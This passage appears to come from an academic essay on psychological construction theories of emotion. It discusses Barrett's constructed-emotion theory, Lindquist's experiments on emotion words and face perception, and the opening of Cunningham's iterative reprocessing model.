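When participants experienced fear in physical danger, more than half of the active voxels were in areas that were not active for fear under social threat. These areas included the insula, which helps to process sensations from the body, and areas involved in action and in processing spatial surroundings. Fear under social threat instead involved areas associated with evaluating oneself and others. The areas active for fear in both situations were also active for anger, and most were active for planning too. No area responded more to fear than to each of the other three words in both situations, but an area in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did respond this way to anger.

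The result fits Barrett's theory well, but the experiment has several limits. Some of the difference between the two fears had little to do with fear, since about 17 percentage points of the 53% in the table came from areas that responded more after physical danger whichever word the participant heard. Most of the rest, 35 points, depended on the combination of word and situation, and this part best supports the theory. The researchers also ignored any cluster of activity smaller than about one cubic centimetre, so they could have missed a small fear circuit in the brainstem.

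The most important limitation is that the experimenters gave participants the word "fear" and asked them to experience it, so the participants did not categorize their feelings unprompted. The study therefore shows that brain activity differs when people apply the same emotion concept in different situations, but not that they need the concept to be afraid. Appraisal theorists would also expect the two fears to differ.

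### The ingredients

In 2006 Barrett named core affect and conceptual knowledge as the two basic components of an emotion. Her 2014 list of psychological ingredients includes affect, categorization, attention and language, and she leaves it open to additions. She separately proposes a set of general-purpose brain networks but says they do not match the ingredients one to one, so affect and categorization need not each have their own network. Barrett and Wager's group analyzed brain-imaging studies and found six groups of areas that tend to be active together during emotion, including circuits associated with language, executive control and vision (also described in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*).

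According to Barrett, information from the body, the world and past experience is always present, and attention helps to determine what kind of mental state a person has. When she attends mainly to sensations from her body, she experiences an emotion. When she attends mainly to sensations from the world, she has a perception, though her affect may still colour it, as when a forest seems menacing. When she attends mainly to what her own mind is producing, she has a thought.

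Words help children learn emotion concepts by linking occasions that may have little else in common, and language also contributes when adults categorize their own states. Barrett called the role of language "intrinsic" in 2006, but she did not say that a person must silently name an emotion to have it. Because she thinks emotions are emergent, she holds that researchers can't fully understand any ingredient by studying it alone. This makes the theory hard to test, as she acknowledges, since most statistical methods work by separating causes.

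### Where Barrett departs from Russell

Russell and Barrett agree about core affect and the lack of a fixed package for each emotion, but they disagree about what categorization does. Russell holds that people categorize an episode that has already taken shape, whereas Barrett holds that categorization helps produce the episode. In Barrett's theory, categorization shapes what Alice feels, how her body responds and what she does next. Without it, she would have core affect and behaviour but no fear.

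Russell and Barrett also differ on how Alice's distress comes to be about the bear. Russell treats this as attribution, which is separate from categorizing her state as fear. Barrett thinks it happens during categorization, because a situated conceptualization already includes an object.

Barrett and Bliss-Moreau group Russell's theory with Schachter and Singer's as theories in which emotion develops in stages. The grouping is a little unfair to Russell, since his components can overlap and recognizing an emotion can affect what follows. The real difference between Russell and Barrett is whether a case of fear can exist that nobody has categorized. Russell says it can. In 2006 Barrett said emotions exist only when someone experiences them, although the person need not be aware of doing so.

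Russell could say that a rat that freezes when threatened has many of the components of a fear episode. Barrett thinks the question of whether the rat is afraid has no scientific answer until someone specifies a point of view. In her view, a human observer who applies the concept of fear to the rat's freezing perceives fear, but there is no fear from the rat's point of view because it has no such concept. She accepts that the rat may have a dedicated circuit for freezing, but she does not define emotions as actions.

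Barrett says her theory would be false if someone showed that an emotion can occur without conceptual knowledge. An experimenter could look for a creature that lacks emotion concepts but still responds to threats much as people do. Barrett could describe its state as unpleasant core affect with defensive behaviour, though, while Russell might call the same state fear. Experiments can show what concepts add to such a state, but they can't decide between Barrett and Russell until the two agree on what counts as an emotion.

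## Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

In the conceptual act theory, Alice feels distress and her brain makes it into fear by categorizing it. Barrett revised this account into the theory of constructed emotion in a book and a paper published in 2017. In the new theory, Alice's brain constantly predicts what will happen next and prepares her body for it. When it builds these predictions from her past experiences of fear, it creates a new instance of fear.

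### Why the brain predicts

The theory starts from the brain's most basic function, which Barrett and Lida argue is to manage the body's energy, not to build up knowledge about the world. Running, learning and fighting infection all use resources. An animal that uses them efficiently has more left for mating and raising young. It also needs to search for food less often, so it spends less time exposed to predators.

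Allostasis means regulating the body by predicting its needs before they arise. Homeostasis usually reacts, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating after a room has cooled. If Alice's heart sped up only after her legs had run short of oxygen, she would start running slowly, so her brain has to estimate in advance what she is about to do and how much energy it will take. Interoception supports allostasis by modelling the condition of her body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* quotes Barrett's 2017 claim that allostasis and interoception are "at the anatomical and functional core of the nervous system".

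Prediction also helps the brain deal with ambiguity. The brain receives signals from the eyes, ears and internal organs but has no direct access to their causes. A pounding heart may come from a threat, a flight of stairs or too much coffee. The signals are also incomplete. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, note that up to half of the information in visual signals disappears along the optic nerve. The brain therefore has to infer the causes of its signals, which it does by treating the present as similar to something in the past.

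### From prediction to fear

Applied to Alice and the bear, the theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Her brain recombines parts of past experiences that resemble her present situation, including the present state of her body. These might include earlier frights, encounters with large animals and stories about bears.
2. The result is a set of candidate predictions. In one she runs, in another she backs away, and in a third she stands still. Each includes the changes in heartbeat and breathing that would support the action, and the sensations that would follow from it.
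3. Her brain starts sending commands to her organs and muscles. Copies of these commands, called efference copies, go to the sensory areas of the brain, where they serve as predictions of what she will see, hear and feel.
4. Signals arrive from her eyes, ears and body. They confirm some predictions and conflict with others.
5. The candidate that fits best guides her movements and categorizes the signals. She runs, and she experiences fear of the bear.

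In this theory, a concept is the set of candidates in step 2. The candidates may have little in common physically, since running and standing still make different demands on the body. They belong together because they serve the same purpose in that situation, such as avoiding harm.

In the theory, the process never stops, although the numbered steps make it look as if it starts with the bear. Alice's brain was already predicting a calm walk, and the bear's arrival made that prediction fail. A prediction error is a mismatch between the signals the brain expected and those it received. It can come from something unexpected, such as a growl, or from the absence of something expected, such as the next step on a dark staircase. The brain can use the error to correct its current prediction and to make better ones in future, which is how the theory explains learning.

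The brain can't treat every error as important, because many are only noise. In statistics, a measurement is more precise the less it tends to vary. In theories of the predicting brain, precision is the weight the brain gives a signal according to its estimated reliability. On a dark path, for example, a blurred shape should count for less than it would in daylight. Barrett and Miller propose that the brain also weights errors by how useful they are likely to be for regulating the body. A faint rustle could then get a lot of weight because missing a bear would be so dangerous.

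In this account, preparing to act comes before the experience of fear, which reverses the common-sense view that Alice runs because she feels afraid. This resembles William James's view, and *A two-tier model of abduction* traces the theory's core insight to that tradition. But James thought the bodily changes had to occur before anyone could feel them. In Barrett's theory, the brain predicts the sensory effects of these changes as it initiates them, so the experience can begin before the heart has sped up.

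### A worked example

The same signal can mean different things in different places. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) gives the example of a sudden patter, which someone hears as a pigeon taking off in an open street but as a stranger's footsteps in a dark alley. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how something similar could happen with emotions. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration and don't come from Barrett.

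Suppose that Alice has a pounding heart and quick breathing, and that her brain is considering only fear and excitement. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability of getting these signals if that candidate is correct. Let it be 0.8 for fear and 0.4 for excitement. The prior is the probability of each candidate before the signals arrive, and it depends on where she is. The rule is then:

probability of fear = (0.8 × prior for fear) ÷ [(0.8 × prior for fear) + (0.4 × prior for excitement)]

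| Setting | Prior for fear | Prior for excitement | Calculation | Probability of fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller coaster | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 ÷ 0.52 | about 0.46 |
| Dark alley | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 ÷ 0.76 | about 0.95 |

The bodily signals favour fear by two to one in both settings. On the roller coaster, this doesn't outweigh the prior, so excitement remains slightly more probable. In the alley, fear was already more probable before the signals were considered.

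One simple way to add precision is to raise both likelihoods to a power, which changes how much the signals count. With a power of zero, Alice's brain ignores her body, and the probability of fear on the roller coaster stays at its prior of 0.30. With a power of two, the signals count as if her brain had received the same evidence twice, and the probability rises to about 0.63. So a rider whose brain gives a lot of weight to her pounding heart could be afraid on a ride she would otherwise have enjoyed.

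The example treats the bodily signals as given, but in Barrett's theory the predictions help to produce them. If Alice's brain predicts danger in the alley, it will speed up her heart, and her pounding heart will then seem to confirm the prediction. The example also assumes that the brain selects the most probable candidate. Barrett and Miller suggest that the goal of prediction may be to limit the energy needed to live, rather than to minimize error as such. On that view, it could make sense for a brain to prepare for an attacker who probably isn't there.

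### What changed from the conceptual act theory

West and colleagues describe the conceptual act model as an earlier name for the theory of constructed emotion. Barrett and Lida say the later theory came out of "a major shift in scientific approach". The table lists four apparent changes of varying size.

| | Conceptual act theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Something the person categorizes | A feature that the brain computes while categorizing |
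| Emotion concept | Memories from which the brain builds a version to suit the situation | Predictions that the brain builds to suit the situation before the signals arrive |
| The body | A source of affect, which concepts can also influence | What the brain is regulating, and the reason it categorizes at all |
| Words | An ingredient of emotion | An aid to learning and sharing concepts |

The clearest break from the earlier account is in the status of affect. Barrett and Lida now explicitly deny that emotions arise from categorizing affect. When Alice's brain constructs her fear, it constructs her distress as part of it, along with features such as threat and novelty. Each emotion also doesn't need its own typical affect, and Barrett and Lida allow that some instances of anger are pleasant.

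Other writers have been slow to notice this change. *A two-tier model of abduction* (December 2025) still describes emotion in Barrett's theory as core affect followed by an act of categorization. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* similarly describes emotion in her theory as constructed from core affect and context. An objection to the idea that people categorize a raw feeling may be valid against the 2006 theory but not apply to the later one.

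The body's new role is also a substantial change, although Barrett already thought in 2006 that an emotion concept could alter a person's heart rate and prepare them to act. She has since added a reason for categorizing. By grouping the present with past events that made similar demands on the body, the brain can prepare for those demands in time. Appraisals also become less important as causes. Barrett and Lida regard them as descriptions of how a person experiences a situation, such as finding it threatening or unfamiliar, and hold that the brain constructs these features along with the rest of the emotion.

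Some critics doubt that a theory of emotion should start from bodily regulation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, in which rewards and punishers produce emotions, and emotions provide the goals of action. It objects that Barrett doesn't base her theory on rewards and punishers. Her theory does include them, since reward and threat are among the features that the brain computes. But Rolls uses them to explain emotions, whereas Barrett tries to explain rewards and punishers by the same process that constructs emotions. She therefore needs to explain why a brain treats one thing as a reward and another as a threat. Allostasis is a plausible explanation for food and predators, but it is less obvious how it would explain Alice's pleasure in a frightening film.

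Barrett's account of concepts has changed less than readers might infer from the new vocabulary. The conceptual act theory already had no fixed script for each emotion, and by 2014 Barrett was describing categorization as usually predictive. The later theory makes prediction the general rule and drops the idea of a stored concept that the brain retrieves and applies. In *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, Barrett concludes that the old distinctions between a category, a concept and an exemplar (a remembered example) no longer hold.

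One consequence is that nobody has a single concept of fear. Barrett and Lida suggest that fear of starving in the woods, fear on a roller coaster and fear of rejection by a lover may each have a different best example, even for the same person. They add that, from a constructionist perspective, it isn't meaningful to ask what makes all instances of fear cases of fear. This is hard to accept as it stands, because if Alice's brain makes fear out of past instances of fear, something must have led it to group those instances together. According to the theory, she learned the grouping from other people, with the help of words.

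Barrett and Lida give words a smaller role than Barrett's earlier conceptual act theory, which counted language among the ingredients of emotion. They present words mainly as an aid to learning, especially for abstract categories. They also list words, alongside goals and affect, among the features that an instance of emotion can have, but do not say that every instance needs a word. The earlier theory didn't require people to name their emotions either, so the change is only partial.

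The evidence that words help people learn emotion categories is mixed. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them labels as feedback did not make learning easier. This counts somewhat against the theory, though adults who already know hundreds of emotion words may not need the help that a two-year-old does. When they wrote their article, van Heijst and colleagues knew of no studies that had tested the theory with infants.

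Barrett and Lida think that people also benefit from sharing emotion concepts. If Alice and her husband have learned similar concepts, each can better predict what the other will do, so living together takes less energy. Barrett and Lida think a culture passes on emotions through these shared concepts. Children inherit brains that can learn to construct fear and anger, and they learn from the people around them which kinds to construct.

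The later theory also changes the question about other animals. Barrett and Lida hold that all animals categorize, and they cite evidence that even bacteria do, but animals differ in how abstract their categories can be. A category based on shape or smell is fairly concrete, whereas an emotion category groups events that may look, sound and feel different but serve a similar purpose. They think the larger association areas of the human brain may let humans form more abstract categories than other primates can. Whether a rat can be afraid would then depend on how abstract its predictions are, and its lack of words would not be enough to settle the matter.

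### The dispute over emotions and feelings

In their 2023 article, van Heijst and colleagues proposed that basic emotion theory explains emotions and Barrett's theory explains feelings, in which case the two theories would conflict much less. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) define an emotion as a response to an outside event that regulates the body and promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes that occur during an emotion. On these definitions, Alice's racing heart would belong to her emotion, and her experience of it would be her feeling.

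In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett and fifteen co-authors, including Lindquist, argue that this separation of objective bodily states from subjective feelings relies on misleading simplifications and misrepresents their theory (Barrett, Atzil et al., 2025). They also say that the two theories can't be reconciled, because the theories start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

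Barrett's theory fits badly with a division in which basic emotion theory explains the emotion in the body and hers explains only the feeling. In Barrett and Lida's account, the predictions that give Alice her experience of fear also include the commands that speed up her heart and move her legs, so the theory covers more than feelings. Her brain constructs the experience and the bodily state together, rather than deriving the experience from a bodily state that was already complete. Barrett and Lida add that bodily changes have no emotional meaning of their own, so the body does not contain a finished emotion for basic emotion theory to explain. A smile, for example, can be part of anger if the person's brain predicts that smiling will intimidate someone.

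The two sides also use "allostasis" differently. Van Heijst and colleagues defined it in 2023 as maintaining homeostasis and returning the body to it, which makes it sound like a reaction to disturbance. Barrett and Miller insist that allostasis is predictive and computationally distinct from homeostasis. Someone who adopts the first definition could easily suppose that the body reacts first and the brain then makes sense of the reaction, which Barrett's theory denies.

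In their 2025 reply, van Heijst and colleagues kept the distinction between emotions and feelings and declined to argue about which theory is right. They hold that feelings depend on emotions but that emotions don't necessarily depend on feelings, so researchers can study the bodily side separately and compare it across species. Their best example is the movement that pulls back the lips and the corners of the mouth. It seems to signal submission or appeasement in aggressive encounters among many primates, including humans, even though people smile with many different feelings. They partly agree with Barrett's warning against applying human emotion categories to chimpanzees, but they expect some similarities because humans and chimpanzees shared ancestors until six to eight million years ago.

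The exchange makes clear that Barrett's theory is about the body and behaviour as well as experience, but it doesn't settle whether the theory is true. The appeasement smile is some evidence that a facial movement can have an inherited function. Barrett could reply that it has this function only in certain contexts, and that appeasement isn't an emotion. Barrett and her co-authors may also be too pessimistic about comparing the theories. Both theories are meant to explain why Alice's heart races and why she runs, so in principle their predictions about her can conflict and be tested.

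### Categorization in the brain

Barrett and Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extend the theory to categorization in general in an article that circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026. They think that categorization begins with a plan for action that suits the situation. A good pet, a good mouser and an impressive zoo animal call for different actions, so the brain constructs a different category of cat for each. In the usual account, which they oppose, the brain detects edges, fur and purring, combines them into an animal, matches the animal to a stored category of cat and only then decides whether to pet it.

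Barrett and Miller propose that categories start as summaries in the brain's limbic areas, which help to control the internal organs. They base this proposal on the layout of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer sheet. Sensory areas have many small neurons that respond to fine detail. As signals move towards the limbic areas, they pass to fewer, larger and more densely connected neurons, so the brain compresses many details into a few summaries, such as "threat". In the other direction, a summary like "threat" can expand into detailed commands for the heart and legs, and into predictions about what the eyes and ears will pick up next.

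Several findings support these claims. In the first visual area of the cortex, about 90% of the connections bring signals from other parts of the cortex, and far fewer bring signals that started in the eye. Neurons there also change how they respond depending on context, which would be odd if each one only detected a fixed feature. Researchers have also linked slower brain rhythms to signals travelling outwards from the limbic areas and faster rhythms to incoming sensory signals. The slower rhythms may let some of the incoming activity through and block the rest.

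Brain scans also provide good evidence that the brain doesn't regulate the body separately from the rest of mental life. Researchers scanned 90 people at very high resolution, repeating an earlier study of 550, and found a network that connects the limbic areas to deeper structures that control the body. This network overlaps with others involved in memory, attention and movement. But the scans only show which areas tend to be active together, not whether one area is sending predictions to another.

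Much of the evidence has the same gap. A large number of outgoing connections gives the brain the means to predict, but counting connections can't show what they carry. Barrett and Miller present the central claim, that categories begin in the limbic areas, as a hypothesis. One study they cite found that learning a category changed brain activity most in an area towards the limbic end of the cortex, but the researchers did not record from the limbic areas themselves, which would be the most important test.

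Very little of this evidence concerns fear or anger. Barrett and Miller think their approach is especially useful for emotions, because instances of one emotion vary so much and instances of different emotions can be so alike. However, a basic emotion theorist could accept everything they say about cats and still hold that an inherited circuit responds to bears. To choose between these views, researchers would need to record from the limbic areas and the suspected fear circuits while an animal faces different threats. Barrett's theory predicts that activity in the limbic areas will come first and depend on what the animal has learned to do in each situation.

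## Lindquist: language as context and as ingredient

Barrett gives words a part in emotion in both of her theories, but she has said less about what they do. Kristen Lindquist, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, has made this one of her main subjects. She is developing Barrett's programme, and has added a more detailed account of the role of words and many of the experiments that test it. She began the work at Boston College with Barrett and Russell, later framed it in terms of the conceptual act theory, and now writes within the theory of constructed emotion.

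### From context to ingredient

In *Language as context for the perception of emotion* (2007), Barrett, Lindquist and Gendron start from the ambiguity of faces. In one photograph, the American politician Jim Webb looks angry if you see only his face, but the full picture shows him celebrating an election victory. They also cite an experiment in which people judged posed expressions of fear to be anger 60 to 75% of the time when the faces came with information typical of anger.

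They hypothesized that "language functions as a context in emotion perception", as the victory celebration does for Webb's face, except that this context is in the perceiver's mind. Suppose another hiker sees Alice's wide eyes as she runs from the bear. On this hypothesis, the word "fear" and what the hiker knows about fear would help the hiker decide what Alice's face means, even if the hiker never says the word. The hypothesis is about how the hiker perceives Alice, not about Alice's own fear. It does not specify when language has its effect. The word might help the hiker choose between interpretations of a face she has already perceived, or it might change what she perceives, for example by directing her attention to certain features.

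The claim later became stronger. In *What's in a Word?*, Lindquist and Gendron (2013) wrote that language plays "a constitutive role in emotion perception", which suggests that language is part of the perception and not just an influence on it. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, extended this to feelings, calling language "constitutive of both emotion experiences and perceptions". In a review with the same main title, Lindquist (2017) described language as an "ingredient" that psychological constructionists consider "necessary, but not sufficient" for emotion. Affect is another essential ingredient, and she thinks it doesn't depend on language, so a baby can feel good or bad without words.

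These claims differ. A context can alter a perception without being part of it, as dim light does. Something can also be necessary without being an ingredient, as an oven is for baking a cake.

Lindquist doesn't seem to hold consistently that language is strictly necessary for emotion. That view implies that infants and other animals have no emotions, yet she concludes only that their emotions are "likely quite different" from those of adult humans. She also says the field still lacks clear causal evidence that language is a critical ingredient.

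### Why a shared word might help

Lindquist and Gendron describe people who frown at a coworker, pout after getting a parking ticket, seethe silently at an insult and smile at a misbehaving child. An English speaker could call all four angry, but someone who saw only the faces and settings would have little reason to group them together. Apples are much easier to group, because most look and taste fairly similar.

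The proposed solution is the word, which supplies the regularity that the instances lack. Each time a child hears "angry", the word sounds much the same, even though the faces, actions and settings differ. She stores it along with what she saw, heard and felt, so hearing it again links the new occasion to the earlier ones. This gives her a reason to look for a less obvious similarity, such as somebody having been thwarted or wronged. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack describe the word as the "glue" that holds the concept together.

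This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the instances having little in common. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack say that emotion concepts include abstract information, such as the idea that sadness is about loss. If a child could notice that theme by watching what happens to people, the word "sadness" might speed up her learning but not be necessary for it.

Words could have three roles in this account:

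- **Acquisition:** a child learns what anger is partly by hearing people call things "anger".
- **Access:** someone who already has the concept uses it more readily when the word comes to mind.
- **Constitution:** the word, or the brain's representation of it, is part of the emotion or of the perception of it.

Evidence for one of these roles isn't automatically evidence for another. A map can help someone learn a route, but she may not need it once she knows the way. Lindquist's theory clearly gives words the first two roles. The term "constitutive" suggests the third, but in the mechanism the 2015 paper describes, language helps people acquire and use concepts. Even if the concept of fear is part of Alice's fear, and the word "fear" helped her form that concept, it doesn't follow that the word is part of her fear.

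### Learning emotion concepts

There is good evidence that words help infants form categories in general. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack report that hearing two different words helps nine-month-olds recognize that there are two distinct objects, whereas hearing two different tones does not. Ten-month-olds who heard a single word for a varied set of cartoon creatures learned to treat them as one category. But by 2015 nobody had directly tested whether infants learn emotion categories this way.

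The evidence about emotion comes mostly from older children. When experimenters asked two-year-olds to put only the faces that matched an angry face into a box, the children also put in the sad, disgusted and frightened ones. Three- and four-year-olds began to leave out the sad and frightened faces as they learned the words for those emotions. Learning the words may have helped them tell the faces apart, but noticing the differences could also have given them more reason to learn the words.

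An experiment by Ogren and Sandhofer gives better evidence that words help. According to Frye and Lindquist's *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, three-year-olds in the experiment matched faces to emotional situations more successfully when they heard a label for the specific emotion. Irrelevant labels, and labels that conveyed only whether the emotion was good or bad, did not help.

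Jennifer Fugate and colleagues used chimpanzee expressions, such as a scream and a display of bared teeth, to avoid the problem of what people already know. Some adults learned a nonsense word for each expression, while others only looked at the pictures. All of them then compared images from a series in which one expression gradually blended into another. Only those who had learned the words perceived a boundary between the two expressions. But in the experiment van Heijst and colleagues described, labels did not make it easier for American adults to learn three foreign emotion categories.

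Words may matter most for learning the same concepts as other people. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack describe a computer simulation in which artificial agents learned to categorize colours. Agents that learned alone could tell colours apart, but each ended up with its own set of categories. In another version, one agent named a colour and a second guessed which colour it meant, then adjusted its associations according to whether the guess was right. These agents eventually developed the same categories. By analogy, a child might form some emotion concepts alone but need words to learn the ones her parents use.

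### Repeating a word until it loses its meaning

If you say "anger" aloud 30 times, it starts to sound like a meaningless noise. Psychologists call this semantic satiation, and they use it to make a word's meaning briefly less accessible with little effect on the rest of a person's vocabulary. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* describes research on the N400, a brain wave that responds to meaning. After 30 repetitions of a word, the N400 differed less between related and unrelated words that followed, which suggests that the repetition interferes with meaning.

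*Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments that used satiation with students. Russell was a co-author, although his own theory gives language a more limited role. On each trial, a student said an emotion word aloud either three or 30 times and then judged one or two posed faces. The table gives the average results for trials on which the faces showed the emotion the student had just named.

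| Students | Judgment | After 3 repetitions | After 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Does this face match the word? | 1,306 milliseconds | 1,362 milliseconds |
| 40 | Do these two faces match each other? | 918 milliseconds | 953 milliseconds |
| 37 | Do these two faces match each other? (854-millisecond limit) | 41% correct | 36% correct |

The students were reliably slower after 30 repetitions in the first two experiments. The drop in accuracy in the third was only marginally significant (p = .10). The second experiment is more informative than the first because the students could compare two faces without using the word.

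It is less clear that losing the meaning of the particular word caused the difficulty. In the first two experiments, students also tended to be slower after 30 repetitions of an emotion word that did not match the faces, and the slowing did not differ reliably between matching and non-matching words. The researchers suggest that satiating one emotion word may weaken access to related ones. This is possible, but they had no unrelated words such as "car" for comparison.

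In the third experiment, the effect of repetition did depend on whether the word was relevant. But overall accuracy was only about 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Many of the errors were probably late answers, in which case this experiment also partly measured speed.

Another possibility is that the students perceived the faces normally and were just slower to name them silently. Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues (2012), in *Emotion Words Shape Emotion Percepts*, tried to rule this out. Their first experiment, with 60 students, left open whether satiation affected how people saw a face or how they remembered it. The second, with 48 students, made use of the fact that people usually respond faster to a picture they have just seen. A typical trial went as follows:

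1. The student said either an emotion word, such as "anger", or an unrelated word, such as "future", 30 times.
2. A face showing an emotion appeared for a quarter of a second. If the student had repeated an emotion word, the face showed that emotion.
3. After a brief scrambled image, the same face or a different one appeared. By then the meaning of the repeated word should have begun to recover.
4. The student judged whether the eyes of this second face were close together or far apart.

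After repeating an unrelated word 30 times, students responded about 119 milliseconds faster when they saw the same face twice than when they saw two different faces. After repeating an emotion word 30 times, they were only 40 milliseconds faster, which was not reliably different from zero. Gendron and colleagues infer that students perceived the same photograph differently depending on whether they had access to the word's meaning. Fatigue can't explain the result, because students did the same amount of repetition in both conditions. Slower naming is also unlikely to explain it, since the students were judging the distance between the eyes and didn't need to name an emotion.

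This is the best evidence so far that words affect perception itself, but the results from another condition complicate that interpretation. On some trials the students said an unrelated word 27 times and then an emotion word three times. Three repetitions should leave the meaning of the emotion word accessible, so seeing the same face twice should have helped as usual. But the saving was 51 milliseconds, and again it was not reliable. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the sudden change of word slowed people down, and they did not analyse this condition further. Another possibility is that saying any emotion word just before seeing a face disrupts the effect, whether or not the word has lost its meaning.

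### Emotion words and pictures of situations

In two online experiments with American adults, Doyle, Gendron and Lindquist tested whether the word "disgust" helps people read a face only because it reminds them of disgusting situations (*Language is a Unique Context for Emotion Perception*, 2021). If so, seeing such a situation should help at least as much as the word.

On each trial, participants saw an emotion word, a picture of an emotional scene or a blank rectangle for a quarter of a second. The scenes included a dying elderly person and an infected wound. A face then appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants had to pick it out from two photographs of the same person, one sad and one disgusted. The table shows how often they were right.

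| Shown before the face | First experiment (164 people) | Second experiment (171 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Picture of a situation | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Blank rectangle | 90.5% | 90.9% |

The first experiment used only two words but 30 pictures, so the words may have been less distracting than the pictures. The second used five words and five pictures for each emotion, with pictures of similar visual complexity. People were still slightly more accurate with the words, but not faster. Accuracy was highest with the words "sadness" and "disgust", at 94.2%, while synonyms such as "sorrow" and "repulsion" were not reliably better than the blank rectangle.

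Doyle and colleagues explain the advantage by the same mechanism as before. A picture shows one disgusting thing, but the word "disgust" is the same for every instance, so it can bring a wider range of knowledge to mind.

A simpler explanation is that participants used the word as a hint. Whenever they had to choose between a sad face and a disgusted one, the word they had just seen named the right answer, so someone who had barely noticed the face could still have picked correctly by remembering the word. The pictures gave the same hint less directly. The researchers included trials with neutral faces so that people couldn't rely on the hint every time, but it would still have worked on all the trials they analysed. A better test would include trials on which the word was misleading.

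The comparison was also between emotion words and pictures, not emotion words and written descriptions of situations. So even if the advantage is real, it might come from using words of any kind. For example, reading "an infected wound" might help people recognize disgust as much as reading "disgust" does.

### From other people's faces to one's own feelings

The satiation experiments and those of Doyle and colleagues suggest that words can influence how people judge posed expressions in photographs. They don't show that words influence what people feel, because the researchers did not try to make anyone afraid or angry and did not measure anyone's feelings.

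Barrett's theories link the two, since they hold that people use emotion concepts to make sense of both other people's faces and their own bodies. If that is right, evidence about faces makes it more likely that words also help to shape feelings. But this link is part of the dispute. The hiker who sees Alice has only her face and movements to go on, while Alice has a pounding heart, a bear in front of her and an urgent need to act. Words may matter more when people have less other information. A basic emotion theorist could accept all these findings about faces and still say that Alice's fear does not depend on words.

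Researchers have done fewer experiments on felt emotion. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack describe one in which people who encountered words for fear before listening to unpleasant music became more averse to risk than those who encountered words for anger. This suggests that a word can affect an emotional state, but not that the word is part of it.

### Words as seeds for predictions

Frye and Lindquist propose that concepts learned through words in early childhood "seed" the brain's emotional predictions for the rest of a person's life. In their example, a runner sees something long and thin on the path. Her brain predicts an instance of fear and prepares her body to flee from a snake. Her eyes then supply information that doesn't fit the prediction, and she sees that the object is a stick, although her heart may race a little longer. Afterwards, her concept of fear may change slightly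 to reflect how seldom she meets snakes on her runs.

On this view, words may matter most years before an emotion occurs, when they help a child group varied events together as fear. As an adult, she can use the resulting concept to make predictions whether or not the word comes to mind. Satiation experiments can't test this, because they interfere with a word only briefly, in people who learned the concept long ago. Researchers would need to follow children as they learn emotion words and see whether their emotions change afterwards.

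A study by Nencheva and colleagues partly addresses this. They used parents' reports of young children's everyday emotions and found that anger followed a more organized pattern in children who had the word for it, even after accounting for age. But the finding is correlational, and parents who have heard a child say "angry" may also be more likely to notice and report anger.

Frye and Lindquist also appeal to much the same brain connections as Barrett and Miller, but those connections don't show that the concepts came from language.

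The account brings Lindquist close to Barrett and Lida, who treat words mainly as an aid to learning and sharing concepts. Frye and Lindquist still call language "a core part of emotion construction in the brain", but on the grounds that words help people to acquire, organize and update what they know. This claim is weaker than the 2017 review's, because it doesn't imply that every emotion includes a word. On this account, someone who learned the concept of fear through language could lose the word, keep the concept and still be afraid. Patients who no longer understand emotion words are an imperfect test of this, because their illness often damages the concepts as well.

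## Cunningham: emotions as patterns of evaluation over time

Fear and anger are close together on Russell's map, and Barrett and Lindquist distinguish them mainly by the concepts a person uses. William Cunningham, a social psychologist, also considers how a person's evaluations change over time. In his account, two people can feel equally bad at the same moment but have different emotions because things had been going well for one and badly for the other.

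Cunningham's theory of emotion began as an explanation of why people's quick reactions so often differ from their considered opinions. In *Attitudes and evaluations* (2007), Cunningham and Zelazo proposed the iterative reprocessing model, in which a person evaluates the same thing repeatedly, using more information each time.

### One system that runs repeatedly

Cunningham and Zelazo define an attitude as a fairly stable set of ideas about whether something is good or bad. An evaluation is a person's judgment of that thing at one moment, including whether to approach or avoid it. Alice's attitude to bears might combine a childhood fondness for them with the knowledge that they can kill people. Her evaluation of the bear on the path depends on which of these ideas is active, what the bear is doing and what she wants.

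Many psychologists at the time thought people had two separate systems of attitudes, one fast and unconscious, the other slow and conscious. This would explain why someone can sincerely report no racial prejudice and still show signs of it in a test of reaction times. Cunningham and Zelazo thought one system could explain both results. In their view, a quick reaction comes from a few passes through the system and a considered opinion from many, so neither is the person's "true" attitude.

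Early passes can influence later ones. Someone with mixed views of Bill Clinton who happens to think of his good points first is more likely to see him as a great president than as an adulterer. More passes don't guarantee a better judgment. A person can keep re-evaluating something without considering anything new, which Cunningham and Zelazo suggest may happen in rumination.

They propose that two opposing drives determine how long the process continues. People want their evaluations to match how good or bad things really are, but they also want to save effort. Ability and the time available also affect how long it lasts.

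### The film, one pass at a time

Cunningham and Zelazo linked the passes to particular areas of the brain. Applied to Alice watching *Aliens*, their model would run roughly like this:

1. Rough information about the monster reaches her amygdala through the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. She evaluates the monster as bad and is inclined to avoid it.
2. This evaluation sets off changes in her body, partly through the hypothalamus, and her heart speeds up.
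3. Her amygdala receives more detailed information about what she is seeing, along with information about the state of her body from areas such as the insula. She evaluates the monster again.
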